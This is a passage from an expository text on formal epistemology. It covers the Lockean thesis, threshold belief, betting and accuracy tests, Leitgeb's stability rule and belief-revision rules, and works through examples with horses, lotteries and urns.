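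When the lists are equally long, t drops out, and the test requires only that some world occur more often on the first list. When n is 0, the difference must be at least mt in some world. For the three horses, m is 3 and the difference is 2 in every world, so t can be at most 2/3. If t is a fraction of whole numbers, the test is also complete, meaning that a belief set that passes it for all pairs of lists fits some measure at threshold t.

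Van Eijck and Renne approach the fixed-threshold problem through logic and interpret belief as willingness to bet. If the threshold is p/q, someone who believes A will pay p dollars for a ticket that pays q dollars if A is true. Her expected gain is q·P(A) − p, which is positive exactly when P(A) > p/q. Their formal language has one symbol for certainty and another for belief. Among other things, its basic axioms require that an agent believe whatever she is certain of, never believe a contradiction, be certain about what she does and does not believe, and believe anything she is certain follows from one of her beliefs.

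These axioms are sound at every threshold, which means that no agent of this kind violates them. They are complete at none, because the bettor with the seven lines obeys them all and no measure fits her. For a threshold of one half, Van Eijck and Renne add three conditions:

1. The agent never believes both X and its negation.
2. If she does not believe the negation of X, she believes every proposition that is strictly weaker than X.
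3. Suppose every world occurs at least as often among Y₁, …, Yₘ as among X₁, …, Xₘ. If she believes X₁ and does not believe the negation of any other X, she believes at least one Y.

The second condition holds because if the negation of X has a probability of at most 1/2, X has a probability of at least 1/2. Any strictly weaker proposition adds at least one world, and Van Eijck and Renne give every world a positive probability, so the weaker proposition has a probability above 1/2. The third condition holds because the Xs have a total probability above m/2, so the Ys do too, and at least one Y must exceed 1/2. The bettor with the seven lines satisfies the first two conditions but fails the third, because she believes all seven lines and none of their negations, although every horse occurs three times among the lines and four times among the negations.

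With all three conditions, the axioms are complete for a threshold of one half, a result that Van Eijck and Renne credit to a 1980 book by Lenzen. The proof depends on one half being its own complement. At a threshold of 0.7, not believing the negation of X guarantees only that X has a probability of at least 0.3, and the second condition fails.

Van Eijck and Renne suggest a replacement based on the odds factor, t/(1 − t), which measures how many shares of size 1 − t fit into t. At a threshold of 0.7, the ratio is 2⅓. If three propositions are mutually exclusive and the agent does not believe the negation of any of them, each has a probability of at least 0.3, so their disjunction has a probability of at least 0.9 and she must believe it. At 0.75, the ratio is exactly 3, and three such propositions may have a total probability of only 0.75, so one more world must be added to guarantee a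 total above the threshold. Both rules are cases of the counting test. Van Eijck and Renne suspected that a full set of conditions for higher thresholds would need a list condition tied to the threshold. The counting test is such a condition, with small changes for their strict threshold and positive probabilities.

### When ties can go either way

The bettor with the five horses was nearly a Lockean. Suppose horse 5 has a 60% chance of winning and each of the others has 10%. The four propositions in the balanced lists then all have probability 0.8. Everything else she believes has a probability of at least 0.9, and everything she doesn't believe has a probability of at most 0.8. At a threshold of 0.8, she departs from the Lockean rule only by believing some of the propositions exactly at the threshold and not others.

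Some philosophers do not count this as a fault. In *The Representation of Belief*, Wilhelm (2016) says that a measure represents a belief set if the agent believes every proposition with a value above one half and none with a value below it. The agent may or may not believe propositions at exactly one half. Wilhelm wants to support Kenny Easwaran's view that beliefs are the real mental states and degrees of belief are only a mathematical summary of them. On that view, a measure that leaves a few ties undecided can still be a good summary.

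Wilhelm's condition for representability uses rankings of propositions by confidence, constructed from the agent's beliefs. In each ranking, if she believes a proposition, she is at least as confident of it as of its negation. If she does not believe it, she is at least as confident of its negation as of the proposition. If she believes it but not its negation, she is strictly more confident of it than of its negation. If at least one such ranking satisfies an axiom due to Dana Scott, some measure represents her beliefs.

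Scott's axiom concerns two balanced lists. If someone is at least as confident of each item on the first list, except perhaps the last, as of its counterpart on the second, then they must be at least as confident of the second list's last item as of the first list's last item. In Wilhelm's example, a policewoman chases a thief who has run left, right or straight on. The first list is "left" and "straight on or right", and the second is "straight on" and "left or right". She thinks "left" more likely than "straight on", so she should not think "straight on or right" more likely than "left or right".

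Wilhelm argues that a rational person's beliefs should allow at least one such ranking, though he grants that the axiom may seem too complicated for rationality to require. His condition gives Easwaran less independent support than it appears to, because looking for a suitable ranking is nearly the same as looking for a measure. Scott proved that a complete ranking with the contradiction at the bottom, strictly below Ω, obeys the axiom exactly when some measure produces it. The condition is also not necessary for representability, because it requires strict confidence where a tie would be enough.

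In *Lockean Beliefs, Dutch Books, and Scoring Systems*, Rothschild (2021) gives two tests that also work at other thresholds. The first uses bets that pay one dollar if a proposition is true. At threshold t, an agent will buy such a bet for t dollars on anything she believes, and will sell one at the same price on anything she does not believe. She will also accept larger or smaller stakes, with the price in proportion. As Rooyakkers (2025) explains in *Dutch Strategies, Accuracy-Dominance, Lockean Beliefs, and their Plannings*, Rothschild proved that some probability measure fits her beliefs, with ties left open, exactly when no collection of these bets loses money in every world.

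In the earlier example with three horses, someone who believes of each horse that it will lose, with a threshold of 0.7, pays $2.10 for three bets and collects $2 whichever horse wins. The bettor with the seven lines buys a bet on each line and sells one on each negation, so the prices cancel out whatever the threshold. Whichever horse wins, it is on three lines and in four negations, so the bettor collects $3, pays out $4 and loses a dollar. In the example with five horses, the two bets bought and the two bets sold cancel out exactly, so the bettor loses nothing.

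Rothschild's second test uses accuracy instead of money. In Easwaran's scheme, as Molinari (2022) presents it in *Imprecision and the representation of belief*, a true belief earns R points, a false belief loses W points, and not believing a proposition scores 0. Believing A has an expected score of R·P(A) − W·(1 − P(A)), which is positive exactly when P(A) > W/(R + W). If a false belief loses three times as many points as a true belief earns, the agent does best to believe propositions that are more than 75% probable. At exactly 75% she expects the same score either way, so this approach leaves ties open without a separate stipulation.

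The bettor with the seven lines can improve her score without risk by giving up her belief in each line and believing its negation instead. Whichever horse wins, four of these seven beliefs will then be true instead of three. She now believes exactly the propositions that contain four or more horses, as she would if she gave each horse an equal chance and used a threshold of one half.

Easwaran found belief sets that no measure represents, even though no rival set is at least as accurate in every world and more accurate in some. His scoring counts every proposition equally. Rothschild's test lets some propositions count more than others, and any belief set that no measure represents then has a rival that is more accurate in every world.

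The betting test assumes that people who merely lack a belief will sell bets on it at a set price. But someone who has no idea whether a coin landed heads may not want to sell bets on it at any price. For simplicity, Rooyakkers sets suspended judgement aside and treats everything an agent does not believe as something she disbelieves. A person with probabilities and a threshold has a reason to sell at the set price, but it is less clear what reason a person with only beliefs has.

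### When the evidence varies

Both kinds of argument extend to plans for changing beliefs. Rooyakkers considers plans for what to believe after each of several possible pieces of evidence. He proves that a plan maximises expected accuracy exactly when, for every piece of evidence E with positive probability, the agent plans to believe every proposition whose probability given E is above t and none whose probability given E is below t. This leads to the relation "B has probability at least t given A", which we can again read as "given A, the agent believes B". If A has probability 0, the usual convention is that she believes everything given A.

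Cut and Cautious Monotonicity fail for this relation, and so does Or. For a counterexample to Or, suppose horses 1, 2 and 3 have chances of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the threshold is 0.6. Horse 1 has a probability of 2/3 given that horse 2 lost, and also given that horse 3 lost. But "horse 2 lost or horse 3 lost" is true whichever horse wins, so given that disjunction, horse 1's probability stays at 0.5. The agent therefore believes that horse 1 won given each disjunct, but not given the disjunction.

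The philosopher James Hawthorne built a system called O from six weaker rules that still hold. Three are uncontroversial: the agent believes A given A, equivalent evidence leads to the same beliefs, and she believes whatever follows from any one of her beliefs. The other three are cautious versions of rules in System P.

| Rule | In words | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Very Cautious Monotonicity | If she believes "B and C" given A, she believes C given "A and B". | Discarding the worlds outside B can only raise the probability of "B and C". |
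| Exclusive Or | If A and B exclude each other, and she believes C given A and also given B, she believes C given "A or B". | The probability of C given "A or B" is an average of its probabilities given A and given B. |
| Weak And | If she believes B given A, and "A and not C" has probability 0, she believes "B and C" given A. | Adding C removes only worlds with probability 0. |

P is O plus the And rule, which lets us recover Cautious Monotonicity. Suppose the agent believes B given A and also C given A. By And, she believes "B and C" given A, and by Very Cautious Monotonicity she must then believe C given "A and B". Cut and the full Or rule also follow.

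*A Utility Based Evaluation* shows that, because the rules of O hold at every threshold, anything we derive with them is at least as probable, given its evidence, as the least probable premise. If the premises have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, we can set the threshold at 0.8, and the conclusion must have a probability of at least 0.8. The And rule can produce a conclusion less probable than any of its premises, which is how the lottery reasoning gets from near-certainties to a contradiction.

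All these rules have the form "if the agent has certain conditional beliefs, she has a further one", and logicians call them Horn rules. In *The Quantitative/Qualitative Watershed for Rules of Uncertain Inference*, Hawthorne and Makinson (2007) showed that no set of Horn rules with finitely many premises completely captures the threshold relation. They also studied conditions of other forms, one of which reveals something that Horn rules do not.

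Two racegoers, Ann and Bob, each have a belief threshold of 0.6 and think there is an even chance of rain. Ann gives the horse Fireball a 0.9 chance of winning in the rain and a 0.4 chance on dry ground, and Bob reverses these numbers. Each gives Fireball a 0.65 chance overall, so both believe that Fireball will win. Given rain, only Ann believes it, and given dry weather, only Bob does. The conditional beliefs that Ann and Bob share obey every Horn rule that holds for threshold agents, because if both have the beliefs in a rule's premises, both have the one in its conclusion. But no single threshold agent could have exactly these shared beliefs. Her overall probability for a win would be an average of her probabilities given rain and given dry weather, so at least one of those would have to reach the threshold. This requirement has an "or" in its conclusion, and no collection of Horn rules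 can express it.

System O does not yield every finite-premise Horn rule that holds for the threshold relation. Hawthorne and Makinson had hoped it would, even if Horn rules cannot capture everything about the relation, but Paris and Simmonds (2009) refuted this in *O IS NOT ENOUGH*. They also showed that adding any finite number of rules to O still leaves out some sound ones, and they specified an infinite set of rules from which all the sound ones follow.

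## The stability rule: believing what stays probable

With the three horses at 3:2:1 and a threshold of 0.6, a Lockean agent believes that horse 2 will lose and that horse 3 will lose, but not that both will. To make her beliefs closed under logic, she must either accept the conjunction, which has probability 1/2, or give up one of the two beliefs. Leitgeb proposed in 2013 that her strongest belief should stay probable whatever she learns, unless the evidence refutes it. If she learned that horse 1 had lost, "horse 3 loses" would still have probability 2/3, but "horse 2 loses" would fall to 1/3. So she should keep her belief about horse 3 and drop the one about horse 2.

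A non-empty proposition X is stable at threshold t, where ½ ≤ t < 1, if P(X | E) > t for every proposition E that has positive probability and shares at least one world with X. The stability rule makes the smallest stable proposition the agent's strongest belief, and she believes everything it entails. A stable proposition's probability must exceed t, whereas a Lockean agent also believes propositions whose probability equals her threshold. We can assume that every world has positive probability, since deleting worlds with probability zero changes nothing else.

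Only the strongest belief has to be stable. Suppose four horses have chances of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, and the threshold is one half. "Horse 1 wins" is stable, because evidence consistent with a world never lowers that world's probability. The agent believes this, and therefore also believes the weaker claim that horse 1 or horse 3 will win. Yet if she learned that horse 1 had lost, the weaker claim's probability would drop to 0.05/0.4, or 1/8.

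### Checking one world at a time

The definition is tedious to check directly, because it covers every piece of evidence consistent with X. A quicker test uses the odds factor again, k = t/(1 − t), which is 1 at a threshold of one half and 9 at 0.9. A proposition X is stable exactly when every world ω in X satisfies

P(ω) > k · P(Ω∖X),

where Ω∖X is the set of worlds outside X. In other words, each world in X must be more than k times as probable as everything outside X put together.

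To see why, suppose X is stable and take any world ω in it. Let E be the proposition that either ω or some world outside X is actual. Then P(X | E) = P(ω) / (P(ω) + P(Ω∖X)), which exceeds t exactly when P(ω) > k · P(Ω∖X). So every world in a stable proposition passes the test.

Conversely, suppose every world in X passes, and let E be any evidence that contains a world ω from X. The part of E inside X is at least as probable as ω, so it is more than k times as probable as everything outside X. It is therefore more than k times as probable as the part of E outside X, so P(X | E) > t.

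With the 3:2:1 horses and a threshold of 0.6, k is 1.5. "Horse 3 loses" passes because the less probable of its two worlds has probability 1/3, which is more than 1.5 times the 1/6 probability of the world outside it, or 1/4. "Horse 2 loses" fails because ω₃, one of its worlds, has probability 1/6, while ω₂, the world outside it, has 1/3. Gkikas (2015), in *Stable Beliefs and Conditional Probability Spaces*, proves a version of this test in a wider setting, where agents can also condition on evidence of probability 0.

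### Why there is always a smallest stable proposition

The stability rule requires that no two stable propositions can both be smallest. This holds because, of any two stable propositions, one contains the other. Gkikas gives a short proof, adapted here to the present setting. Suppose X and Y are stable and neither contains the other. Let Z be the set of worlds that belong to exactly one of them. Z shares a world with X and a world with Y, so P(X | Z) and P(Y | Z) are both above t, and hence above one half. But no world in Z belongs to both X and Y, so these two probabilities add up to at most 1, which is a contradiction.

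The stable propositions therefore form a chain, each inside the next, with Ω at the end. With finitely many worlds, the chain has a smallest member. Belief is also closed under conjunction, because if one stable proposition entails A and another entails B, the smaller of the two entails both.

The proof needs a threshold of at least one half. If two worlds are equally likely and the threshold is 0.4, each world on its own is stable. Someone who believed everything that follows from any stable proposition would then have contradictory beliefs.

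### Finding the strongest belief

Each world in a stable proposition outweighs all the worlds outside it combined, so it is certainly more probable than any one of them. This means that we only have to look at the top of a ranking by probability:

1. Rank the worlds from most to least probable, and take the first.
2. Add up the probabilities of the worlds not yet taken, and multiply the total by k.
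3. If the last world taken is more probable than the result, stop. The worlds taken so far are the strongest belief.
4. Otherwise, take the next world and go back to step 2.

Checking the last world taken is enough, since it is the least probable one so far. The procedure always ends, at the latest when no worlds are left. Ties don't affect the result, because the procedure can never stop between two equally probable worlds.

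Suppose three horses have chances of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 of winning, and the threshold is one half, so that k is 1. Horse 1 alone fails the test, because 0.40 is less than the remaining 0.60. We then add horse 2 and stop, because its 0.35 is more than the remaining 0.25. The agent believes that horse 3 will lose and nothing stronger. At a threshold of 0.6, k is 1.5, and she would not believe even that, since 0.35 is less than 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. "Horse 3 loses" has probability 0.75, which is above 0.6, but it would fall to about 0.58 if she learned that horse 1 had lost.

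In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets, the procedure takes every world. Each world has probability 0.001, so as long as any worlds remain, they are together at least as probable as the last one taken. The agent therefore believes only that some ticket will win. "Ticket 1 loses" has probability 0.999, but it is not stable, because its probability would fall to one half if she learned that the winner was either ticket 1 or ticket 2.

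Gkikas also discusses an example of Leitgeb's with eight worlds, built from three claims A, B and C. The world in which all three claims are true has probability 0. The table lists the other seven in order.

| World added | Its probability | Probability left over | Worlds so far are stable at thresholds below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B true, C false | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Only A true | 0.342 | 0.118 | 0.743 |
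| Only B true | 0.058 | 0.06 | 0.492 |
| None true | 0.03994 | 0.02006 | 0.666 |
| A and C true, B false | 0.018 | 0.00206 | 0.897 |
| Only C true | 0.002 | 0.00006 | 0.971 |
| B and C true, A false | 0.00006 | 0 | 1 |

At a threshold of one half, the agent believes A, B and not-C. At 0.6 she no longer has an opinion about B, but she still believes A and not-C. At 0.75 the first five worlds remain open, and her strongest belief is that if C is true, then A is true and B is false. Raising the threshold weakens her beliefs, and can do so abruptly. The set of the first two worlds has probability 0.882, but it just misses stability at 0.75.

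### When Lockean beliefs are closed

Lockean agents sometimes have closed beliefs too. Call the Lockean threshold λ, to keep it apart from the stability threshold t, and assume that it is above one half. An agent's Lockean beliefs are closed if and only if there is a set of worlds S, their core, such that

- P(S) ≥ λ, and
- every world in S has probability above 1 − λ.

Suppose her beliefs are closed, and let S be the strongest proposition she believes. She believes S, so P(S) ≥ λ. If some world in S had probability 1 − λ or less, the proposition that this world is not actual would have probability at least λ. She would then believe something S does not entail, so S would not be her strongest belief. For the other direction, suppose P(S) ≥ λ and every world in S has probability above 1 − λ. Anything S entails has probability at least λ, so she believes it. Any other proposition omits some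 world in S, so its probability is below 1 − (1 − λ) = λ, and she does not believe it. She therefore believes exactly what S entails.

For the horses with chances of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the set {ω₁, ω₂} has probability 0.75, and its less probable world has probability 0.35. This set is the core when λ is above 0.65 and at most 0.75. At exactly 0.65, the agent would also believe that horse 2 will lose, but not that horse 1 will win, so her beliefs would not be closed.

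In July 2025, Flaminio and colleagues proved a condition equivalent to this one, which they restated in terms of steps. A probability measure has a step at a world if there are less probable worlds and this world is more probable than all of them combined. Some threshold below 1 gives a closed set of beliefs that includes more than certainties exactly when the measure has a step.

The four horses with chances of 0.6, 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05 are one of their examples. There is a step at 0.6, because the other horses' chances total only 0.4, and another at 0.3, because the last two total 0.1. The Lockean beliefs are closed for λ above 0.5 and up to 0.6, above 0.7 and up to 0.9, and above 0.95. Closure fails in between, so raising the threshold can break closure as well as restore it. At 0.65, for example, the agent believes that horse 1 or horse 2 will win (0.9) and that horse 2 will lose (0.7),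 but not that horse 1 will win (0.6).

A step is the same as stability at a threshold of one half. If S is the core for some λ, each of its worlds has probability above 1 − λ, and 1 − λ is at least the probability of everything outside S. So S passes the stability test with k = 1. Conversely, any S that passes with k = 1 is the core when λ = P(S). Leitgeb found this link between stability and the Lockean thesis: an agent can satisfy the Lockean thesis and have closed beliefs exactly when her strongest belief is stable and her Lockean threshold fits its probability.

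The Lockean threshold and the stability threshold should be set separately. In the three-horse example, {ω₁, ω₂} is the core of a closed Lockean belief set at 0.7, but it is stable only at thresholds below about 0.58. Lowering both thresholds to 0.55 makes the set stable, but the Lockean beliefs are then no longer closed.

### The 2013 rule and the Humean thesis

Under the stability rule, an agent's probabilities and threshold determine her beliefs completely. In *The Stability of Belief* (2017), Leitgeb defends a more permissive principle, the Humean thesis, on which an agent believes A exactly when P(A | E) > t for every E of positive probability that she does not disbelieve. The name comes from Louis Loeb's reading of Hume, on which it is rational to believe a proposition if it is rational to have a stably high degree of belief in it.

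Belief appears on both sides of this condition, so more than one belief set can satisfy it. Each stable proposition S yields one. If S is her strongest belief, the propositions she does not disbelieve are those true at some world in S. Given any of them, S and everything it entails have a probability above t. A proposition that S does not entail is false at some world in S. She does not disbelieve that this world is actual, and given that it is, the proposition has probability 0, so it fails the condition.

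A bettor gives three horses chances of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. At a threshold of one half, she may believe that horse 3 will lose, or only that one of the three will win. Both options satisfy the Humean thesis, but the stability rule allows only the first, which is the stronger belief. Choosing between them amounts to choosing a Lockean threshold, here 0.75 or 1. As Mierzewski puts it, the Humean thesis limits which beliefs can accompany which probabilities without reducing belief to probability.

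Mierzewski gives several reasons for preferring the smallest stable proposition. If t represents the agent's standard for high probability, the stability rule has her believe as many highly probable propositions as she can while keeping her strongest belief stable. The rule also follows if we treat resiliently high probability as sufficient for belief and add closure under logic. Neither of these reasons would persuade someone who thinks that two people with the same probabilities may reasonably differ in how cautious they are. The Humean thesis allows for such differences, and also for standard belief revision, but it does not determine what a given person should believe.

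### Dividing the possibilities differently

An urn contains four red balls, three green and three blue, and someone draws one at random. If the agent distinguishes only "red" from "not red", the two worlds have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. At a threshold of one half, she believes that the ball is not red. Now she starts to distinguish green from blue, which splits the 0.6 into 0.3 and 0.3. "Red" is not stable, because its 0.4 is less than the remaining 0.6. "Red or green" is not stable either, because green is only as probable as blue. Only Ω is stable, so she no longer believes that the ball is not red, although she has learned nothing about the ball and "not red" still has probability 0.6.

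The belief disappears because the finer division adds propositions she could learn. If she learned that the ball is red or green, the probability of "not red" would fall to 3/7. She could not express "red or green" when she had only two worlds.

Irrelevant distinctions can also make a belief unstable. Suppose someone is 99% confident that the shop is open, and she also considers how seven fair coins will land. The coins can land in 128 sequences, so "the shop is open" now covers 128 worlds with a probability of about 0.0077 each. The worlds where it is closed have a total probability of 0.01. If she learned that either the shop is closed or the coins landed in one particular order, the probability that it is open would fall below one half. The belief therefore fails the test at every threshold the rule allows, though with six coins it would still have passed at one half. With enough coins,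 any belief short of certainty fails. Korb's post office argument similarly uses an unrelated lottery to undermine an ordinary belief.

A Lockean agent does not have this problem, because dividing the worlds more finely leaves the probability of "the shop is open" unchanged. But she gives up closure, and there is a simple argument that anyone who keeps closure must accept some dependence of this kind. Suppose an acceptance rule looks only at probabilities, always yields consistent and closed beliefs, and gives the same verdicts however we divide the worlds. If the probabilities are fractions, we can split the worlds until all of them are equally probable, like the ten balls in the urn. The rule then has no basis for ruling out one world and not another, so it must leave them all open. Since its verdicts do not depend on the division, it allowed no uncertain beliefs before the split either.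 The objection is therefore not peculiar to stability, though someone who follows the stability rule can still lose a belief over seven coins.

Leitgeb accepts the dependence and treats it as a feature of belief. On his view, what a person believes is relative to a context, which includes the possibilities she is distinguishing. He uses this to explain why we seem drawn to conflicting beliefs about the lottery. When we ask whether ticket 1 will win, there are two worlds, with probabilities 0.001 and 0.999, and we believe that it will lose. When we ask which ticket will win, there are 1,000 worlds, and we believe only that one ticket will win. In neither context do we believe of every ticket that it will lose.

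This is a fair description of how people talk about lotteries, but it weakens the case for the rule. Closure now holds only within a context. Someone who considers the tickets one at a time will believe of each that it will lose, but she may not combine these beliefs because they belong to different contexts. Kyburg also thought she should not combine them. Leitgeb can still say she reasons by ordinary logic as long as she stays with one question. The theory then needs an account of which distinctions a person is making at a given moment, and her probabilities do not supply one.

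### How much is left to believe

Hans Rott objected in 2017 that Leitgeb's theory is too sceptical, because it seldom lets anyone believe anything that isn't certain. With the 3:2:1 horses and a threshold of 0.8, for example, the agent does not believe that horse 3 will lose, though this has probability 5/6.

Douven and Rott, in *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs*, treat the objection as a question about frequency. They ask how likely the agent is to believe at least one proposition with a probability below 1 if we draw a probability distribution at random, with all distributions equally likely. Rott had calculated the exact answers for three and four worlds.

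| Threshold | Lockean thesis, 3 worlds | Stability, 3 worlds | Lockean thesis, 4 worlds | Stability, 4 worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.846 | 1 | 0.842 |
| 0.7 | 0.990 | 0.637 | 1 | 0.614 |
| 0.8 | 0.840 | 0.405 | 0.992 | 0.371 |
| 0.9 | 0.510 | 0.182 | 0.784 | 0.159 |
| 0.95 | 0.278 | 0.084 | 0.488 | 0.073 |
| 0.99 | 0.059 | 0.015 | 0.115 | 0.014 |

Adding a fourth world makes the Lockean agent more likely to have uncertain beliefs and the agent who follows the stability rule slightly less likely to. Douven and Rott point out that real people distinguish far more than four possibilities. They cite an estimate that a person eventually acquires about a million pieces of knowledge. If these were logically independent beliefs, representing them would take about 10^301,030 worlds. They therefore used Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates a likelihood from many random draws, to extend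 the comparison to hundreds and thousands of worlds.

For the stability rule, we can also get close to the answer by hand. Take a set S containing s of the n worlds. In any distribution that makes S stable, each world in S has k times the total outside probability, plus some surplus. The surpluses and 1 + ks times the outside probability add up to 1. So the distributions that make S stable form a copy of the whole space of distributions, shrunk by a factor of 1 + ks in each of the n − s directions that belong to outside worlds. Since stable sets are nested, no two sets of the same size can both be stable. The chance that some set of s worlds is stable is therefore

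C(n, s) / (1 + ks)^(n − s),

where C(n, s) is the number of sets of that size.

With 1,000 worlds and a threshold of 0.9, there is a probability of 1,000/8,992, or about 0.111, that some set of 999 worlds is stable. All the smaller sets together add less than 0.007. The agent therefore has between an 11% and a 12% chance of believing anything uncertain, while a Lockean agent with the same threshold is certain to believe something uncertain. When the first agent does have such a belief, it is nearly always only that the least probable world is not the actual one.

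Douven and Rott use the same values for the Lockean threshold and the stability threshold because, they say, the same considerations bear on both. According to Mierzewski, Leitgeb answers the figures for high thresholds by suggesting that we can always set the stability threshold at one half and let the Lockean threshold be higher. Douven and Rott themselves note that at one half, a random distribution has probability 1 of yielding an uncertain belief, however many worlds there are.

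That belief may still rule out very few worlds. At a threshold of one half, the agent almost always rules out the least probable world, because it only has to be less probable than the second least probable. By the formula above, the chance that the agent rules out more than three of 1,000 worlds is about 5%.

A defender could also object that the random draws describe someone who knows almost nothing about the question, since in a typical draw with 1,000 worlds, the most probable world has a probability of less than 1%. A person with good evidence will often have most of her probability on a few worlds, and the stability rule then allows her substantial beliefs.

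However, part of the sceptical objection does not depend on random draws. If a stable set S has s worlds, each of them is more than k times as probable as everything outside S combined, so P(S) > ks/(1 + ks). At a threshold of one half, this bound is s/(s + 1), which Flaminio and colleagues also derive for closed Lockean beliefs. Suppose a person leaves twenty yes-or-no questions open and rules out no combination of answers. Her strongest belief then contains over a million worlds, so she can believe something uncertain only if the chance that her strongest belief is false is less than one in a million.

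Leitgeb's appeal to context can help here too, since nobody considers twenty open questions at once, but the contexts have to be very small. At a threshold of one half, a strongest belief with probability 0.95 can leave open at most 18 worlds, which is enough for four yes-or-no questions but not for five. At a threshold of 0.9, it can leave open at most two worlds, which is enough for only one question.

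## What the stability rule selects after new evidence

The stability rule gives an agent one strongest belief for each assignment of probabilities. Applying the rule after she conditions on each possible piece of evidence E gives a selection function σ, where σ(E) is the smallest proposition that is stable under her new probabilities. Mierzewski studied these functions in a master's thesis, *Probabilistic Stability* (2018), and they are the subject of the 2025 representation theorem.

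Conditioning preserves the ratios between the worlds in E, so we don't need to recalculate any probabilities. A non-empty set S of worlds in E is stable given E exactly when every world ω in S satisfies

P(ω) > k · P(E∖S).

This is the earlier test with E in place of Ω. We can run the same procedure on the original probabilities and ignore the worlds outside E.

Take again the three horses with chances of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and a threshold of one half, so that k is 1.

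| What she learns | E | Deciding comparison | σ(E) | Her strongest belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {ω₁, ω₂, ω₃} | 0.40 < 0.60, then 0.35 > 0.25 | {ω₁, ω₂} | Horse 3 loses |
| Horse 3 loses | {ω₁, ω₂} | 0.40 > 0.35 | {ω₁} | Horse 1 wins |
| Horse 2 loses | {ω₁, ω₃} | 0.40 > 0.25 | {ω₁} | Horse 1 wins |
| Horse 1 loses | {ω₂, ω₃} | 0.35 > 0.25 | {ω₂} | Horse 2 wins |
| Horse i wins | {ωᵢ} | No rivals left | {ωᵢ} | Horse i wins |

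The bettor whose selections came from a plausibility ranking had the same table except in the second row, where she still left both horses open after hearing that horse 3 had lost.

### Learning what she already believed

The agent in the new table believes that horse 3 will lose. When she learns that it did, she concludes that horse 1 won. At first, horse 1's probability of 0.40 fell short of the other two horses' combined 0.60. With horse 3 ruled out, it only has to exceed horse 2's 0.35. Horse 1's updated probability is 0.40/0.75, or about 0.53.

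This one row is enough to break two of the standard rules:

- **Cut.** She believes that horse 3 will lose, and given that horse 3 loses she believes that horse 1 wins. By Cut she should already believe that horse 1 will win, but she doesn't.
- **Inclusion.** Her old beliefs and the evidence together entail only that horse 3 lost. She ends up believing more than that.

Preservation holds, since she still believes that horse 3 lost.

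The row also shows, as Mierzewski points out, that no plausibility order produces her selections. Suppose some relation between worlds did. She leaves ω₁ and ω₂ open at the start, so no world in Ω, and hence none in {ω₁, ω₂}, beats either of them. The relation would therefore select both after the news, but she doesn't. The argument doesn't require the relation to be total or transitive. It also holds if worlds can have several copies, as Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor allow, because an unbeaten copy stays unbeaten when other worlds drop out.

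At a threshold of 0.55, k is about 1.22, and horse 1 no longer outweighs horse 2 by enough, so this agent would stay undecided between them. But the same effect can occur at any threshold. At 0.9, it occurs when the chances are in the ratio 95:10:1.

The stable propositions are nested like Grove's spheres, so they can be used to define a ranking. *Probabilistic Epistemic Spaces, Lockean Beliefs, Stable Beliefs and Change* (Flaminio, Godo and colleagues, 2026) explains that this ranking yields AGM revision but does not always agree with updating the probabilities. In the example the spheres are {ω₁, ω₂} and Ω, so an agent who used them would leave both horses open after the news. Her belief would still be stable, so she would satisfy Leitgeb's Humean thesis, but it would no longer be the smallest stable proposition, as the stability rule requires.

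The agent believes that horse 3 will lose and that horse 1 will win if horse 3 loses, but she suspends judgment about which horse will win. This violates Cut, which Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor treat as part of the minimum for a logic, so by their standard her conditional beliefs do not form a logic.

Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, think that agents should behave like this. They distinguish your evidence from the beliefs that go beyond it. When you discover something you had only believed, your evidence gets stronger and can support further conclusions. In their example, someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. Their rule adds up the possible answers, starting with the most probable, until the total reaches the threshold, and you believe that the true answer is one of these. With a threshold of 0.99, you believe that heads will come up within seven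 flips, which has probability 127/128. If you then learn that it did, the probability that it came up within six rises from about 0.984 to 0.992, so you believe that too.

The horse example supports their case. If the agent kept the rest of her table and obeyed Cut, she would have to believe at the outset that horse 1 will win, which has a probability of only 0.40. Someone who wants to keep Cut should instead change the second row so that she remains undecided after the news. But then she would not believe that horse 1 won a two-horse race with odds of 40 to 35, while someone with the same odds who had known from the start that only those two were running would believe it.

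### Why Rational Monotonicity holds

The stability rule satisfies Rational Monotonicity at every threshold, so the agent keeps her beliefs when she learns something she had not ruled out. Mierzewski proves this from the definition of stability, and the test for single worlds gives a shorter proof.

1. Let S = σ(A), and suppose that S shares at least one world with B.
2. Each world ω in S satisfies P(ω) > k · P(A∖S), because S is stable given A.
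3. Learning B can only remove worlds from A∖S. So each world in S ∩ B is also more than k times as probable as everything in A ∩ B that lies outside S.
4. Therefore S ∩ B is stable given A ∩ B. The smallest stable proposition is contained in every other, so σ(A ∩ B) ⊆ S ∩ B ⊆ σ(A).

So new evidence that is consistent with at least one open world cannot make a ruled-out world open. Preservation is the special case where A is Ω, and Cautious Monotonicity also follows.

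Few probabilistic rules have this property, and some philosophers think we shouldn't want it. Lin and Kelly (2012), in *Propositional Reasoning that Tracks Probabilistic Reasoning*, describe two friends, Nogot and Havit, at most one of whom owns a Ford. Nogot shows us car keys and a driver's licence, and Havit does nothing. We come to believe that one of them owns a Ford, mostly because of Nogot. Then we learn that Nogot was pretending. It seems reasonable to give up the belief that somebody owns a Ford, but doing so violates Preservation, because the news is compatible with that belief.

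Suppose the probability is 0.70 that Nogot owns a Ford, 0.16 that Havit does and 0.14 that nobody does, and the threshold is 0.75. "Somebody owns a Ford" then has probability 0.86, which drops to about 0.53 when Nogot is ruled out. An agent who follows the stability rule doesn't have to give up this belief, because she didn't hold it in the first place. For "somebody" to be her strongest belief, Havit alone would have to be more than three times as probable as nobody. In that case, its probability would stay above the threshold after Nogot was ruled out, and she would have no reason to abandon it.

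So the rule obeys Preservation by withholding beliefs that might later violate it. Lin and Kelly would not accept this solution. If Havit happens to own a Ford, the story is a Gettier case, in which a belief is justified and true but is not knowledge, here because the main reason for it is false. Lin and Kelly argue that any theory of rational belief that models the case must violate Preservation. A defender of the stability rule has to reply that the belief was not rational in the first place, which is a strong claim because the believer has just seen the car keys.

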